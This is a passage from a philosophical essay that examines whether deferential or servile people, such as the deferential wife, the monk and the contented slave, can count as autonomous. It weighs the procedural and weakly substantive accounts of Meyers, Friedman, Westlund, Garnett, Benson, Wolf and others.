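Historical tests struggle to rule out servility because parents can teach deference by the same methods they use to teach honesty. Several philosophers therefore examine how a deferential woman now thinks and decides, rather than how she became deferential. Servility might weaken her ability to work out what she wants or to answer for what she does, or it might amount to letting someone else rule her. A critic who showed any of these could deny that she governs herself without having to argue that subordination is bad.

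We can test these proposals on people who defer in different ways. One wife defers to her husband and cannot say why. Another defers just as much but defends it fluently. A soldier obeys her officers and a monk obeys his abbot because each has taken a vow. Many readers think something is wrong with the first wife's self-government, but few want to condemn the soldier or the monk.

### Knowing what one wants

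Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a competency, a set of skills that people can learn and can exercise well or badly. Skills of self-discovery help a person find out what she feels and wants, skills of self-definition help her decide what sort of person to be, and skills of self-direction help her act accordingly. Meyers wants to capture "the difference between doing what one wants and doing what one really wants". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the authentic self on her view is the changing set of traits that emerges as a person uses these skills. She does not assume that people already have a finished true self to discover.

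Upbringing can damage some of the skills and leave others intact. Meyers thinks Western girls learn to be emotionally perceptive, which helps with self-discovery, but get less help with self-definition and self-direction. She thinks the reverse tends to hold for boys. She also distinguishes episodic autonomy, the ability to decide well in particular situations, from programmatic autonomy, which concerns large questions such as whether to have children or a career. Hill's deferential wife may run a household with great skill but never have treated the course of her life as something to decide. Meyers can call that a lack of autonomy without saying what the wife ought to have decided.

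But a woman who has the skills can use them and still choose deference. The fluent wife may have done so, and so may the monk, since monks usually spend years examining their motives before their final vows. The inarticulate wife is more likely to fail the test, although Meyers thinks feelings contribute to self-knowledge, and a person can know what she wants without being able to explain it.

Meyers accepts this consequence in a much harder case. She writes that some women who comply with norms of genital cutting have concluded that marriage, children or tradition matters more than bodily integrity, and she doesn't rule out that they chose autonomously. She recommends education programmes that ask women to explore their feelings about sexuality, to empathise with the families of girls who died, and to imagine the lives of women who share their religion but not their culture. These exercises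 strengthen introspection and imagination without dictating a conclusion. But the choice of exercises is less neutral, since asking women to imagine the comforts of tradition would train the same skills.

On Marilyn Friedman's simpler test, a person acts autonomously when she acts on wants that she has endorsed on reflection, consciously or not, and that express what she deeply cares about. Friedman applies this to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Coercion makes the woman's choice less likely to reflect her real concerns, but Friedman thinks the choice still can. The woman may even foresee that staying will reduce her autonomy later, and still care more about keeping her marriage.

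Friedman holds that such a choice passes a threshold and counts as autonomous, but that the woman is less autonomous than one who repudiates "autonomy-devaluing norms". This view is attractive because it lets people respect the decision and still regret something about it. But the ranking is hard to justify. Friedman also says that autonomy comes in degrees because some people have a more sophisticated capacity for reflection than others. By that measure, a nun who has thought about obedience for thirty years should rank above a woman who rejects patriarchy because her friends do. If the nun ranks lower because of the norms she accepts, Friedman's account is content-neutral in deciding who passes the threshold but not in ranking the people who pass it.

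The ranking would also miss some people. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, discusses a Duke University student who performed in violent, misogynistic pornography and said it made her feel like a "strong, independent woman". She values autonomy highly, so Friedman would find no norm that lowers her ranking. Martin argues that proceduralists look mainly for outside pressures such as punishment, lack of schooling or another person's control, and so overlook the culture that teaches a woman what being powerful or sexually free means. A woman could be very good at self-discovery and still have to describe what she discovers in the terms her culture taught her.

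### Answering for oneself

Andrea Westlund starts with a depressed friend who says that nothing is worth doing. A familiar reaction is "That's the depression talking, not you." The friend may have reflected at length and organised her life around this conclusion, but objections no longer seem to reach her. Westlund thinks a very deferential person can be closed to objections in much the same way, but under the influence of another person rather than depression. She proposes that an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable to outside criticism of the commitments that guide her decisions. Such a person does not have to win the argument or change her mind, and the critic may be imaginary.

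Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, retells the two cases Westlund first used to illustrate the idea. In the first, a friend asks a deferential wife why she has agreed to a move that will disrupt her life. She "casts about for things to say" and finally replies that she just wants her husband to have what he wants. Westlund calls this deep deference, because the wife has no reason for deferring that isn't itself deferential. In the second, a woman Westlund calls the Anti-Feminist also believes wives should let their husbands decide, but she can justify her view and is willing to discuss it. Perhaps she belongs to a religious community whose creed she shares. Westlund says we can take her on as an adversary. She therefore passes the test that the inarticulate wife fails.

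Westlund later described two fundamentalist women whose lives differ even less. Both accept social and personal subordination, but only one "is prepared to take up and respond to the critical perspectives of others". Suppose a cousin asks each of them why her husband alone should decide whether their daughters go to university. The first repeats her husband's opinion and, when the cousin raises a difficulty, tells her to take it up with him. The second thinks about the difficulty, admits that it troubles her, and explains why she still believes her faith requires obedience. Both women still ask their husbands for permission to go out, but Westlund counts only the second as self-governing, because the first doesn't treat any challenge as hers to answer.

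Natalie Stoljar objected that each woman regards her religion as essential to who she is, so the difference cannot be that only one of them has values of her own. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, accepts the point and concludes that authenticity is not enough for autonomy, because a woman may have values that are really her own and still not govern herself. This is a large concession, since Frankfurt and Christman both try to establish that a value is really the person's own.

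Westlund then has to explain why answering to others is part of self-government. John Christman suggested that it helps a person sift her reasons. If so, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions just as well. Westlund replies that a deeply deferential woman may be fully able to examine objections and construct arguments, but she lacks any sense that she owes an answer. An autonomous person feels that demand for an answer as one she also makes of herself.

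Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, doubts that such a condition can be neutral. Holding oneself answerable means applying a standard to oneself, and people disagree about when they owe anyone an answer. Westlund also needs a standard for deciding which challenges are legitimate. A woman who thinks herself unfit to answer is unlikely to hold herself answerable, so the condition seems to presuppose some sense of her own competence and worth. For this reason, Benson considers his own theory weakly substantive, which he does not see as a problem.

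Westlund answers that an autonomous person need not believe in answerability but only has to be answerable, including for any belief that she owes nobody an answer. Similarly, a person can pass Frankfurt's test without endorsing the idea of endorsement. Westlund concedes that formal and weakly substantive theories may not differ much. For her, the important division is between both of these and theories that forbid certain values outright.

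Benson has shown that Westlund's test contains a norm, but so does every test of competence. To show that it favours some values over others, he would need a value that people cannot both live by and answer for, and there is at least one. Suppose a woman believes that a good wife never questions her husband and never answers for herself. Westlund allows her to be autonomous in believing this, provided that she would respond to someone who challenged it. If she lives up to the belief completely, she will not respond, and she fails the test. On this test, a person can value unquestioning obedience autonomously only as long as she doesn't fully achieve it. This limits how an autonomous person can live, although Westlund derives the limit from what self-government involves and not from a view about the worth of wives.

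Fluency in defending one's views is not always enough to pass Westlund's answerability test either. James Rocha put to Westlund the case of Clayton Bigsby, a blind white supremacist in a Dave Chappelle comedy sketch who does not know that he is black. Bigsby has written many books defending his views and could go on defending them after learning the truth, so Rocha thought that Westlund must call him autonomous. Westlund disagrees because answerability requires a certain humility about whether one's commitments can survive criticism, and Bigsby is too confident to consider that he might be wrong.

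The fluent wife therefore passes only if an objection could in principle unsettle her, which seems a sensible way to exclude a polished apologist. But another woman may be unable to entertain the thought that she is inferior to men, and hardly anyone would doubt her autonomy for that reason. If polite, well-argued replies are enough to show that this second woman is answerable, they should be enough for Bigsby too. If the difference is that her certainty is justified and his is not, the test depends on which of them is right.

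Westlund's condition also denies autonomy to someone who is not servile at all. The clinical ethicist Ingra Schellenberg described a patient, Betty, who refused skin-graft surgery that might have saved her life and saw no reason to explain herself to her doctors. Betty had long preferred to be alone. Westlund concluded that she was in the grip of independence and opposition to authority, and so was not governing herself in this decision. This is an odd result for a test that seemed promising because it could detect submission. Schellenberg also warned that socially vulnerable people may be especially likely to feel threatened by demands for justification.

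Westlund responds with limits on who may ask and what counts as an answer. The critic must have a relationship to the person that makes sense of the question, such as being a neighbour or a fellow member of the moral community. The person may answer by reflecting in private, or by repairing or ending a relationship. These limits make the theory more humane, but they also make it harder to tell who fails the test. The inarticulate wife, for example, might answer her friend's question by thinking about it privately for weeks.

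Lee concludes more modestly that anyone who doubts a woman's autonomy should ask for her reasons before deciding, but that autonomy does not consist in being ready to give them. Articulate people can hide the effects of an oppressive upbringing, even from themselves. Lee also wonders how different the Anti-Feminist is if her only reason for obeying her husband is that the Bible tells her to. Westlund replies that the Anti-Feminist remains open to further conversation.

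Some women never get the chance to defend their values to anyone. Stoljar pointed out that people learn to answer challenges through education and open debate, which many societies deny to girls, so Westlund's condition may be hardest to meet where oppression is worst. Westlund maintains that a woman who would respond to a challenge is autonomous even if nobody ever challenges her. Most people hold some values that nobody has questioned, and it would be wrong to deny their autonomy for that reason alone.

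The contented slave can pass a test of answerability too, since he may defend his decision eloquently while his owner controls every hour of his day. The chapter *Answerability* raises a similar objection, that being able to answer for oneself may be enough for moral responsibility but is not enough for autonomy, which also depends on a person's circumstances.

### Deference as rule by another person

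Garnett agrees that deferential people often give evasive or parroted answers, but points out that some are clear-eyed and untroubled about what they do. He therefore looks for the loss of autonomy in the relation between the wife's decisions and her husband's will. His argument runs as follows:

1. Part of ruling oneself is not being under the rule of someone else.
2. A person has a disposition of practical deference if she treats someone's wanting a thing as an especially weighty reason in itself for bringing it about, whatever the thing is.
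3. A robber's threat puts his victim in this position. She has a strong reason to hand over her money because he wants it, and would have an equally strong reason to stand on one leg if he wanted that instead.
4. The deferential wife gives her husband's wishes the same kind of weight without any threat. If he had wanted different guests, she would have thought it just as important to invite them.
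5. So when she acts on his wishes she places herself under his rule, and to that extent she does not rule herself.

None of these steps depends on men and women being equals or on serving a husband being degrading, and the argument would apply equally to a husband who obeyed his wife. It also explains, as Garnett demands, why her loss is a loss of self-government. The account is not strictly content-neutral, because it singles out one disposition by what it is a disposition to do. But he objects to that disposition only because a person who has it hands decisions to someone else.

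The comparison with the robber is the weakest part. He rules his victim because he can hurt her, and without the threat only her willingness remains. Suppose a fan arranges her life around the published wishes of a singer who has never heard of her. She meets Garnett's definition, but it sounds strange to say that the singer rules her. Garnett could reply that her choices still follow the singer's will rather than her own view of what is worth doing. That is true, but it makes the fault sound more like a failure to decide for herself than a relation between two people. Steven Weimer made a related complaint about Garnett's earlier theory, on which people are autonomous to the extent that they can resist subjection to the wills of others. He thought it implicitly relied on a non-social idea of autonomy. Garnett denies this in *Autonomy as Social Independence*.

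The definition excludes much ordinary trust. A patient who takes whatever his doctor prescribes is relying on her judgement about his health, and her wishes are not his reason for taking it. Garnett imagines that the patient discovers an email in which she admits that she has a grudge against him and wants him to take one drug because it will harm him, though she judges another to be best. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take the other drug.

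Love differs from deference in a similar way, because a loving person promotes someone's interests and a deferential one carries out his wishes. A woman may invite her elderly father to live with her because he wants it, or because it would be good for him. The two motives usually lead to the same act, but if he would be better off in a care home, a loving daughter would refuse him and a deferential one would take him in. This contrast leaves out respect, which often leads people to help a friend with a plan they think unwise because it is his life, and nobody would call them servile. Garnett can reply that such respect covers only the friend's own affairs, whereas the wife's deference extends to her clothes, her friends and where she lives.

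Garnett's Doting Wife keeps her autonomy on this account. She puts her husband's interests far above her own, so she moves house for his career and dresses in whatever way benefits him, but refuses to help him smoke. Garnett argues that if her devotion made her less autonomous, we would have to say the same about the parent of a baby, or about a husband and wife who dote on each other. He still thinks her marriage is unjust, because both spouses look after the husband's interests and nobody looks after hers.

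The comparison with the parent is persuasive, but it means that Garnett's account fails to exclude a good deal of servility. On his account, parents who teach a girl to live for her husband's good, rather than to obey him, do not undermine her autonomy. Garnett himself says that Hill's description could fit either woman. Some readers may be troubled mainly by how little the deferential wife counts her own friendships, but Garnett does not treat that as a lack of autonomy.

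Garnett's account does better with wives who can fluently defend their choices. A woman may cite excellent reasons for everything her husband wants, including some that he supplied, and still be following his wishes. Over time, an observer can tell whether she is doing so by watching what changes her mind. If she had six good reasons for moving to a new city and finds six equally good reasons for staying once he loses interest, she is not acting on those reasons. Garnett also describes a woman who has wanted a grand house, Chanel clothes and a traditional marriage since her youth, and who picks a husband with the same tastes. Although she looks obedient, she is not deferring to him, because she would look for another husband if he proposed a new life in a beach hut in Bermuda.

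### Choosing to obey

So far Garnett has considered only the decisions a deferential wife makes within her marriage. She also decides to have that kind of marriage, and since nobody coerces her, he sees no plausible way to deny that this decision can be autonomous. In Clare Chambers's terms, he says, she has second-order autonomy because she freely chooses to defer, but lacks first-order autonomy in the choices she then makes. This distinction is independent of the one between local and global autonomy, since even a single act of deference can have second-order autonomy without first-order autonomy.

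Garnett's example is a soldier who has always dreamed of military service and enlists freely in wartime. At the front she must follow orders and cannot leave, because the army shoots deserters. She has very little autonomy from day to day, but she is living the life she chose.

Garnett argues that the loss still matters when a person has freely accepted it. In Garnett's example, a young man wants to be an architect but takes over the family farm because his father tells him to and he believes that sons should defer. He never decides that he was wrong to do so, but he keeps thinking about the life he gave up. Because nobody forced him, he is more the author of his life than a man whose father held a gun to his head. But he has let his father choose his career, much as a novelist might freely agree to write a book from somebody else's plot. Garnett calls such a life ghost-written and argues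 that a fully self-authored life needs both kinds of autonomy.

A person who wants to obey therefore cannot have a fully self-authored life. If she gets her wish, someone else directs her, and if she doesn't, she has to live in a way she does not want. Garnett infers that a politics committed to promoting self-authorship must also aim to eliminate dispositions to defer. He allows that some deferential lives may be better on balance than some independent ones.

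Like the soldier, the contented slave chose his position freely and remains glad of it, so Garnett's theory gives no ground for denying that the choice was his own. But the soldier's service normally ends, while the slave's does not. If the slave comes to want his freedom, he will have neither kind of autonomy.

The monk is harder to classify. If he follows the abbot because he thinks the abbot understands souls, he is relying on expertise. More probably he obeys because he promised God that he would, and the abbot's wishes matter to him only because of the vow. This doesn't show that he isn't treating those wishes as reasons in themselves, since Garnett counts the robber's victim as deferring even though she cares about the robber's wishes only because of the threat. The deferential wife may likewise obey because she believes that marriage requires it, and if the vow means that the monk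 isn't deferring, her belief should mean that she isn't either.

Garnett's theory therefore seems to exclude the monk as well as the wife, while Meyers, Friedman and Westlund count both as autonomous if they have reflected and can answer for themselves. Marina Oshana also denies that the monk is autonomous. Garnett's view is milder, since he grants the monk second-order autonomy, but he holds that anyone disposed to defer falls short of a fully flourishing life. A monk who regards the surrender of his will as the highest kind of life would reject that claim, and neutral theories of autonomy were meant to accommodate people like him.

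Walsh, who cites Garnett among the critics of procedural theories, defends the view that managing one's own life includes the option not to manage it, provided that the agent was competent and authorised the choice at the start, as it continues, or both. Garnett agrees that a person can make such a choice autonomously, so the two differ mainly over whether the resulting life is self-governed. Which authorisation is required matters a great deal for vows. If authorisation at the start is enough, a soldier who vowed to obey and now longs to desert still acts autonomously when she stays at her post. If authorisation has to continue, her vow cannot make her obedience autonomous on the days when she would take it back.

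A doctoral dissertation, *Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife*, raises the opposite worry about Westlund's account. It accepts her explanation of why the deferential wife lacks autonomy, but argues that anyone who cares about autonomy should also be concerned about the Anti-Feminist, who autonomously commits herself to deep deference. It proposes drawing both women into discussion of their reasons, which may strengthen their autonomy without overriding it.

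Discussion may not be enough when a deferential person has to give consent. Garnett concludes that consent depends on first-order autonomy alone, because someone high on hallucinogenic drugs cannot validly consent to anything, even if he chose to take them. He imagines a deferential wife who tells the staff at a euthanasia clinic that she wants to die mainly because her husband wants it. Even if her choice to be a deferential wife was entirely her own, the staff would have good reason to doubt that her choice to die is. Garnett recognises that treating her as generally unable to consent would be highly disrespectful and could make her oppression worse, and he leaves open when deference should invalidate consent.

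## Self-respect and normative competence: values built into the agent

On Garnett's theory, the deferential wife is no less autonomous for giving little weight to her own friendships and preferences. On weakly substantive accounts she can be, because autonomy requires that a person regard herself in a certain way or be able to recognise certain reasons.

### Hill's diagnosis

Hill explained in *Self-respect reconsidered* (1991) that servile people lack self-respect in the sense that they fail to appreciate their equal basic rights as human beings. A servile person may not know that she is equal to others, or she may know it but value that status too little. Either way, she lets others violate her rights or is too ready to give up exercising them. Nobody has to earn this basic kind of respect through talent or achievement.

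Hill's full description of the wife makes the diagnosis less obvious. Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, quotes some lines that the usual excerpt leaves out. The wife agrees with the women's movement that women are men's mental and physical equals, if not their superiors, but she thinks a woman's proper role is to serve her family. Much of her happiness comes from believing she does this very well, and she says nobody is trampling on her rights. If she thinks a wife has no right to a say in where the family lives, Hill can tell her that she misunderstands her rights. But if she thinks she has the right and sees no reason to use it, Hill must make the moral judgement that she values it too little.

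Hill could accept this, because he was describing a moral defect. Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, takes him to claim that people who fail to properly value their moral rights violate a duty to themselves, and people can violate their duties autonomously. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the wife's moral failure as Hill's explanation of her lack of autonomy, and lists him among the strongly substantive theorists. Hill later admitted that his diagnosis does not fit every lack of self-respect. A man who thinks little of himself because he has no special merits may understand his rights perfectly well.

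Wilson makes self-respect an explicit condition of autonomy: a choice lacks autonomy to the degree that it stems from a failure to respect oneself as someone whose plans and desires matter as much as anyone else's. A self-respecting person must also value her own capacity to reason and her particular interests. On this account, if the wife leaves her friends behind because she thinks her friendships hardly count, her choice is not fully autonomous. The same move could be fully autonomous if she made it because the new city offered both spouses a better life.

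### Losing trust in one's own judgement

In "Free Agency and Self-Worth" (1994), Benson argued that free agency requires a sense of one's own worth. He began with the film *Gaslight* (1944), in which a husband tricks his wife into believing that she is losing her mind. The wife clearly fails a historical test of autonomy, because she would disown her self-doubt if she learned of the trick. Benson therefore changed the story to remove the trick.

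In his version, the wife is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and sometimes has emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician she trusts, sincerely regards her as unstable and "hysterical", in line with the medical opinion of the time. She comes to see herself as incompetent and becomes helpless and disoriented. She can still reason, and she accepts the diagnosis on what seem to be good scientific grounds, so she finds nothing to object to in how she came to doubt herself. Benson concluded that she has lost her autonomy because she no longer feels worthy to act. To feel worthy in his sense, she would have to regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct, given whatever demands she thinks others could appropriately make of her.

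Allen (2008) defends the historical test in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*. The wife approves of her history only because she doesn't know that the diagnosis is wrong. Some false beliefs leave a decision free, as when a person takes an umbrella because of a mistaken forecast, but Allen argues that this one damages the wife's "primary self-esteem", her capacity to evaluate her own abilities, character and conduct. Without it she cannot deliberate properly, and if she knew that, she would reject the process that took it away.

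Allen seems right about this wife. Self-esteem matters on his account because people need it to deliberate, and a critic and a defender of Victorian marriage could agree that she has lost it. But his reply does not exclude servility. He accepts that someone who reflectively takes up a life of servitude as a calling is free. He also denies that a free person must feel able to explain herself to others. His example is Friedrich, who thinks himself a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit. Friedrich may believe that nobody could understand his decision, yet still judge it by his own ideals.

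Trudy Govier's condition is close to Benson's. Her paper *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (1993) describes self-trust as a positive view of one's own motives and competence, and a willingness to depend on oneself and accept the risk of doing so. She discusses women who, after rape or incest, tended to blame themselves and doubt their own judgement. However well such a woman reasons, she can't govern herself by conclusions she doesn't dare rely on. Govier allows that people can also trust themselves too much.

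Carolyn McLeod requires more of self-trust than Govier does. She defines it as optimism about one's competence and moral integrity, connects it with moral responsibilities to oneself, and requires that it be justified. In one of her cases, a woman called Anna is in turmoil after a miscarriage at six weeks. People tell women in her position that it was "a blessing in disguise" or that they could have lost a baby. Anna comes to feel unable to put her emotions into words, partly because nobody treats her grief as grief. Govier could agree with all of what McLeod says about Anna's experience.

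That last requirement helps explain why a woman whose parents taught her that only men understand money may lack autonomy. Her distrust of herself is unjustified, even if she has never questioned it. More strangely, the requirement also implies that a gambler with groundless faith in his own judgement lacks autonomy. He will probably ruin himself, but he seems to be governing himself badly rather than failing to govern himself at all.

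### JoJo and the ability to recognise reasons

Other weakly substantive accounts concern what a person can recognise. The standard example is JoJo, whom Wolf introduced in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He spends his childhood watching his father work and takes him as a role model. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody coerces him, and he would pass Frankfurt's test, because when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes.

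Wolf thinks JoJo is not responsible for what he does, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. She says something similar of the slaveowners of the 1850s, the Nazis, and many male chauvinists of an earlier generation, whose societies encouraged them to act as they did. Lacking control over his deepest values would not by itself excuse JoJo, because nobody has that control. A person can question what her parents taught her, but the self that does the questioning is also partly their work. Wolf proposes that a responsible agent must also be sane, in a sense she adapts from the M'Naghten Rule, the traditional English legal test of insanity. Sider's *Wolf on Freedom* states Wolf's view as three conditions: a person's desires must control her action, her deep self must control those desires, and she must be able to know the truth about factual and moral matters.

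Many people do not share Wolf's intuition about JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, asked students at Bowling Green State University to rate his blameworthiness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "somewhat blameworthy". The students treated his upbringing as a partial excuse. Their average rating was 5.8 when the story gave him no particular upbringing, and 4.77 when it gave him the childhood Wolf describes, in a country cut off from the outside world.

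Even if JoJo is fully excused for his cruelty, he might still be autonomous, because he may run his life by values that are thoroughly his own. Benson revised his early theory partly to separate responsibility from autonomy. The wife's excuse is also disputed. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) rejects Wolf's argument for absolving her of responsibility for her servility, but accepts that victims of deprived circumstances can sometimes justify what they do as a protest against attempts to degrade them.

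Benson's early theory, developed between 1987 and 1991, also requires what he calls normative competence. A competent person is aware of the standards that apply to her, appreciates them, and can use them to evaluate what she might do. Benson holds that these standards come from the people and institutions she is connected with through family, friendship, work and neighbourhood, whereas Wolf takes the relevant standards to be objective moral truths.

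This avoids a dispute about objective morality, but a woman's family and neighbours may have oppressive standards. Benson's college student, who feels bad because she lacks "the right look", is very good at judging herself by the norms of the fashion industry. To show that she is incompetent, Benson would need a standard from outside those norms, and the Stanford entry asks where he could get it. He acknowledged that where the prevailing norms deny women dignity, free agency can look like "a self-destructive goal", and he hoped that women would develop other norms together through consciousness-raising.

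Martin doubts that such women are incompetent. She draws on Susan Bordo's study of anorexia, in which young women starve themselves partly to display a self-mastery that their culture associates with men. Martin thinks the women are acutely aware of this association. Wolf could answer that knowing which norms people follow is different from knowing which norms deserve to be followed. That is a good answer, though only a theorist who relies on moral truth can give it.

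### Why competence is not correct choice

Neither Wolf nor Benson requires people to choose well, so requiring competence rules out no particular act or way of life. Benson says that competent people can still value what is bad, since competence "lies some distance short of perfect evaluative perception". A tyrant who had decent tutors, knows that torture is wrong and orders it anyway because he enjoys it would meet Wolf's condition, even if he did exactly what JoJo does. By the same reasoning, a wife who defers to her husband is competent if she can see the force of the claim that her plans matter as much as his, but not if she could never see any force in it.

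A theorist relies on a value when deciding what counts as an ability. Sider points out that on Wolf's view a bad upbringing takes away a person's freedom and a good one does not, solely because the bad one taught something morally incorrect. Mele's theory could not distinguish a woman who cannot give up an early lesson in equality from one who cannot give up an early lesson in deference. If equality is a moral truth, Wolf can count the first woman as able to recognise the truth and the second as unable.

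This difference is less arbitrary than it sounds. People with good eyesight can't help seeing what is in front of them, and we don't consider this a defect in their sight. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* likewise argues that autonomy depends on being responsive to reasons. But people agree more easily about what an eye chart shows than about what spouses owe each other. Someone who believes in male authority will say that the woman who learned deference sees clearly, and Wolf can't answer him without defending equality.

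### A wife who thinks well of herself

Suppose the deferential wife has all the confidence these theories require. She runs a large household superbly and trusts her own judgement about how to do it. She expects people to respect her for it, and when they criticise her way of life she defends it without embarrassment. She thinks well of herself because she serves her husband well.

The wife seems to have Govier's self-trust and Allen's primary self-esteem. She also meets Benson's 1994 condition, because she regards herself as competent to answer to the demands that she thinks apply to her. The Stanford entry raises the general objection that people who have embraced oppressive norms often have the confidence to explain their commitment to others. McLeod could not object that the wife overestimates herself, since the wife is as good at her work as she thinks. Tanesini traces a "servile" form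 of intellectual self-trust to a warped self-esteem that keeps a person's attention on her own vulnerability. That might describe an anxious wife, but not this one, because she is at ease.

McKinnon (1997), in *Self-respect and the Stepford Wives*, compares the footballer Eric Cantona with the wives in the film *The Stepford Wives*, whom she imagines as real women instead of automata. Both he and the wives believe that they have moral value, and both excel at what they care about, which is football for Cantona and cooking, cleaning and pleasing their husbands for the wives. If self-respect consists of a sense of one's own moral value and success by one's own standards, the wives have about as much of it as he does. But McKinnon's intuition is that they have less.

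McKinnon explains this by the wives' motive: they serve their husbands mainly because they believe their husbands are worth more than they are. Cantona would have the same problem if he played mainly to please a dominant wife. A woman who excelled at housework but was indifferent to her husband's commands would not have it, at least in her housework. McKinnon avoids ranking football above housework, or requiring autonomy or an Aristotelian ideal of flourishing, because people with very different values can respect themselves. She says her explanation imports "only a minimum of values".

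That minimum is enough to settle the wives' case. McKinnon stipulates that the wives believe they have moral value, so the problem must be that they think they have less of it than their husbands. This belief shows a lack of self-respect only if it is false, and so only if husbands and wives are equals. Even if we assume they are, McKinnon's test might not exclude the proud wife, who may deny that she is inferior to anyone and say that service is simply her role.

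Wilson's condition excludes the wife if we judge her by how she treats her own plans rather than by what she says about equality. That seems the right way to interpret a woman who counts her friendships as insignificant, but it relies on a view about how much weight an equal partner should give her own interests. A defender of traditional marriage would say that the wife is her husband's equal and is doing her part.

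Adding equality to the condition also makes it harder to explain why the condition concerns self-government. The woman whom doctors called hysterical had stopped relying on her own judgement, so she was not directing her life by it. The proud wife relies on her own judgement, and she judges that she should serve. Her view of her own importance may be false, but so is an arrogant man's belief that his plans matter more than anyone else's, and few people would say his arrogance makes him less autonomous. Wilson could reply that the man fails to respect others, whereas the wife fails to respect herself. This explains why Wilson treats them differently, but she still has to show that respecting oneself as an equal is part of governing oneself.

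The contented slave raises the same problem, because he can be confident, proud of his work, and proud of having chosen his position knowing what it involved. Theories that require only self-trust allow him to be autonomous. Hill can still say that someone who gives up his rights for life values them too little, but that claim depends on a view of what those rights are worth.

### The thin-or-thick dilemma

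The difficulty is general, and the argument for it depends on a distinction between thin and thick conditions. A condition is thin if people who disagree about subordination could still agree on whether a given person meets it, and thick otherwise.

1. Every condition on how a person reasons, or on how she regards herself, is either thin or thick.
2. A person can meet any thin condition and still sincerely value her own subordination.
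3. A thick condition can exclude her, but only with the help of a judgement about subordination or about people's equal standing.
4. So no such condition can exclude everyone who values her own subordination without relying on a judgement of this kind.

The definitions make the first premise true. Freyenhagen has shown that every test of competence contains norms, so the definitions do not require a thin condition to be free of them. Even consistency is open to dispute. A man who ought to care for his sick mother and also ought to join the resistance may face inconsistent demands without having reasoned badly. Allowing norms about evidence but excluding ethical ones would not help, because, as Freyenhagen points out, reasonable people disagree about what counts as evidence and about where ethics begins. It is easier to establish whether the two sides in this dispute could apply a condition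 together. A feminist and a defender of wifely obedience could agree that the woman in Benson's story has lost confidence in her judgement, but not on whether the proud wife gives her own interests enough weight.

The second premise is the most doubtful. People can bring pride, confidence and skill in reasoning to a life of subordination, but that does not prove that someone who values such a life can meet every thin condition. Westlund and Garnett each propose a fault in the form that deference takes, and Garnett's test would exclude even a very confident wife if she treats her husband's wishes as reasons in themselves. But a woman who answers for herself and devotes her life to her husband's good, whatever he happens to want, passes both tests. The premise is safer if it is weakened to the claim that every thin condition is compatible with some kind of subordination. The argument then shows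 that a thin test will always let some servile people through, but not how many. Subordination often destroys people's confidence, so a test for self-trust may exclude a large share of real cases.

A Kantian might attack the third premise by arguing that anyone who deliberates must treat her own judgement as worth acting on, so a person who denies her own worth contradicts herself. On this argument, a theorist can point out the contradiction without taking sides about marriage. The argument would work against a woman who thought her judgement counted for nothing, but deliberating doesn't commit a person to thinking that her interests weigh as much as everyone else's. The proud wife can trust her judgement completely and still judge that her husband's career matters more than her friends.

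### Three kinds of smuggled value

If the dilemma is sound, a theorist who excludes the proud wife has brought in a value. Opponents often call this smuggling, but they may mean at least three different things by it, some more damaging to the theory than others.

A theorist can value autonomy without affecting who counts as autonomous. But doing so creates a difficulty for liberals who want to justify individual liberty on grounds that everyone can accept. Freyenhagen's example is John Stuart Mill, who defended liberty as the best means to humanity's long-term well-being. Critics can dispute both that claim and Mill's idea of well-being. Requiring autonomous people themselves to value autonomy is a much bigger step. A monk who prized obedience above everything would then not count as autonomous, by definition. McKinnon calls a similar requirement for self-respect "excessively chauvinistic",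 because it would reserve self-respect for people who share one set of values.

A theorist may instead require an attitude or ability that involves values, as Benson, McLeod and Wolf do. This is consistent with Benson's later theory, which he openly describes as weakly substantive. It is harder to reconcile with the views of Diana Meyers, who defends neutrality but thinks that people need self-respect to develop the skills of autonomy. She denies that self-respect is a "masculine or perfectionist value", and she can remain neutral as long as her conception of self-respect is thin.

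Thick self-respect is hard to classify as weakly substantive. Freyenhagen calls a theory directly substantive if it restricts either what an autonomous person may decide or her reasons for deciding it. Wilson's condition restricts her reasons, since a woman may serve her husband autonomously out of love or for money, but not because she thinks she matters less than he does. A theorist who makes self-respect thick enough to exclude the proud wife has in effect ruled out a belief because of its content. Martin sees little difference between Benson's position and Stoljar's openly substantive one, since both trace a woman's loss of autonomy to oppressive norms that she cannot recognise as false.

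How much this matters depends on what the theory is for. Wilson suggests that both sides could agree that the wife lacks some kind of self-guidance, and should then ask what that kind is important for. A thick condition may be well suited to explaining how oppression affects people. But it would be dangerous as a test of whose refusal of treatment a doctor must respect, since a clear-headed woman could lose control over her own body because of her views about marriage.

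Finally, the theorist may forbid particular ends, as Mill did when he denied that anyone could freely sell himself into slavery. The charge of forbidding ends is the most damaging one for anyone who wants to keep self-rule separate from right-rule, because a person could then lose her autonomy merely by wanting the wrong thing. Freyenhagen argues that liberals, at least, need not fear it. Many legal systems cap interest rates and refuse to enforce debt bondage, and Germany's Basic Law voids agreements that restrict the right to form unions. He thinks such limits can belong to a society's idea of autonomy if reasonable people could accept them.

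But a parliament can void a slavery contract to protect equality, without claiming that the man who signed it had no will of his own. Freyenhagen grants that real laws often leave open which justification they rest on. He also discusses autonomy only as the threshold for full legal rights. If he is right, a court may refuse to enforce the contented slave's contract, but the slave's wish to serve could still be entirely his own.

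## Stoljar's argument that oppressive norms cannot be held autonomously

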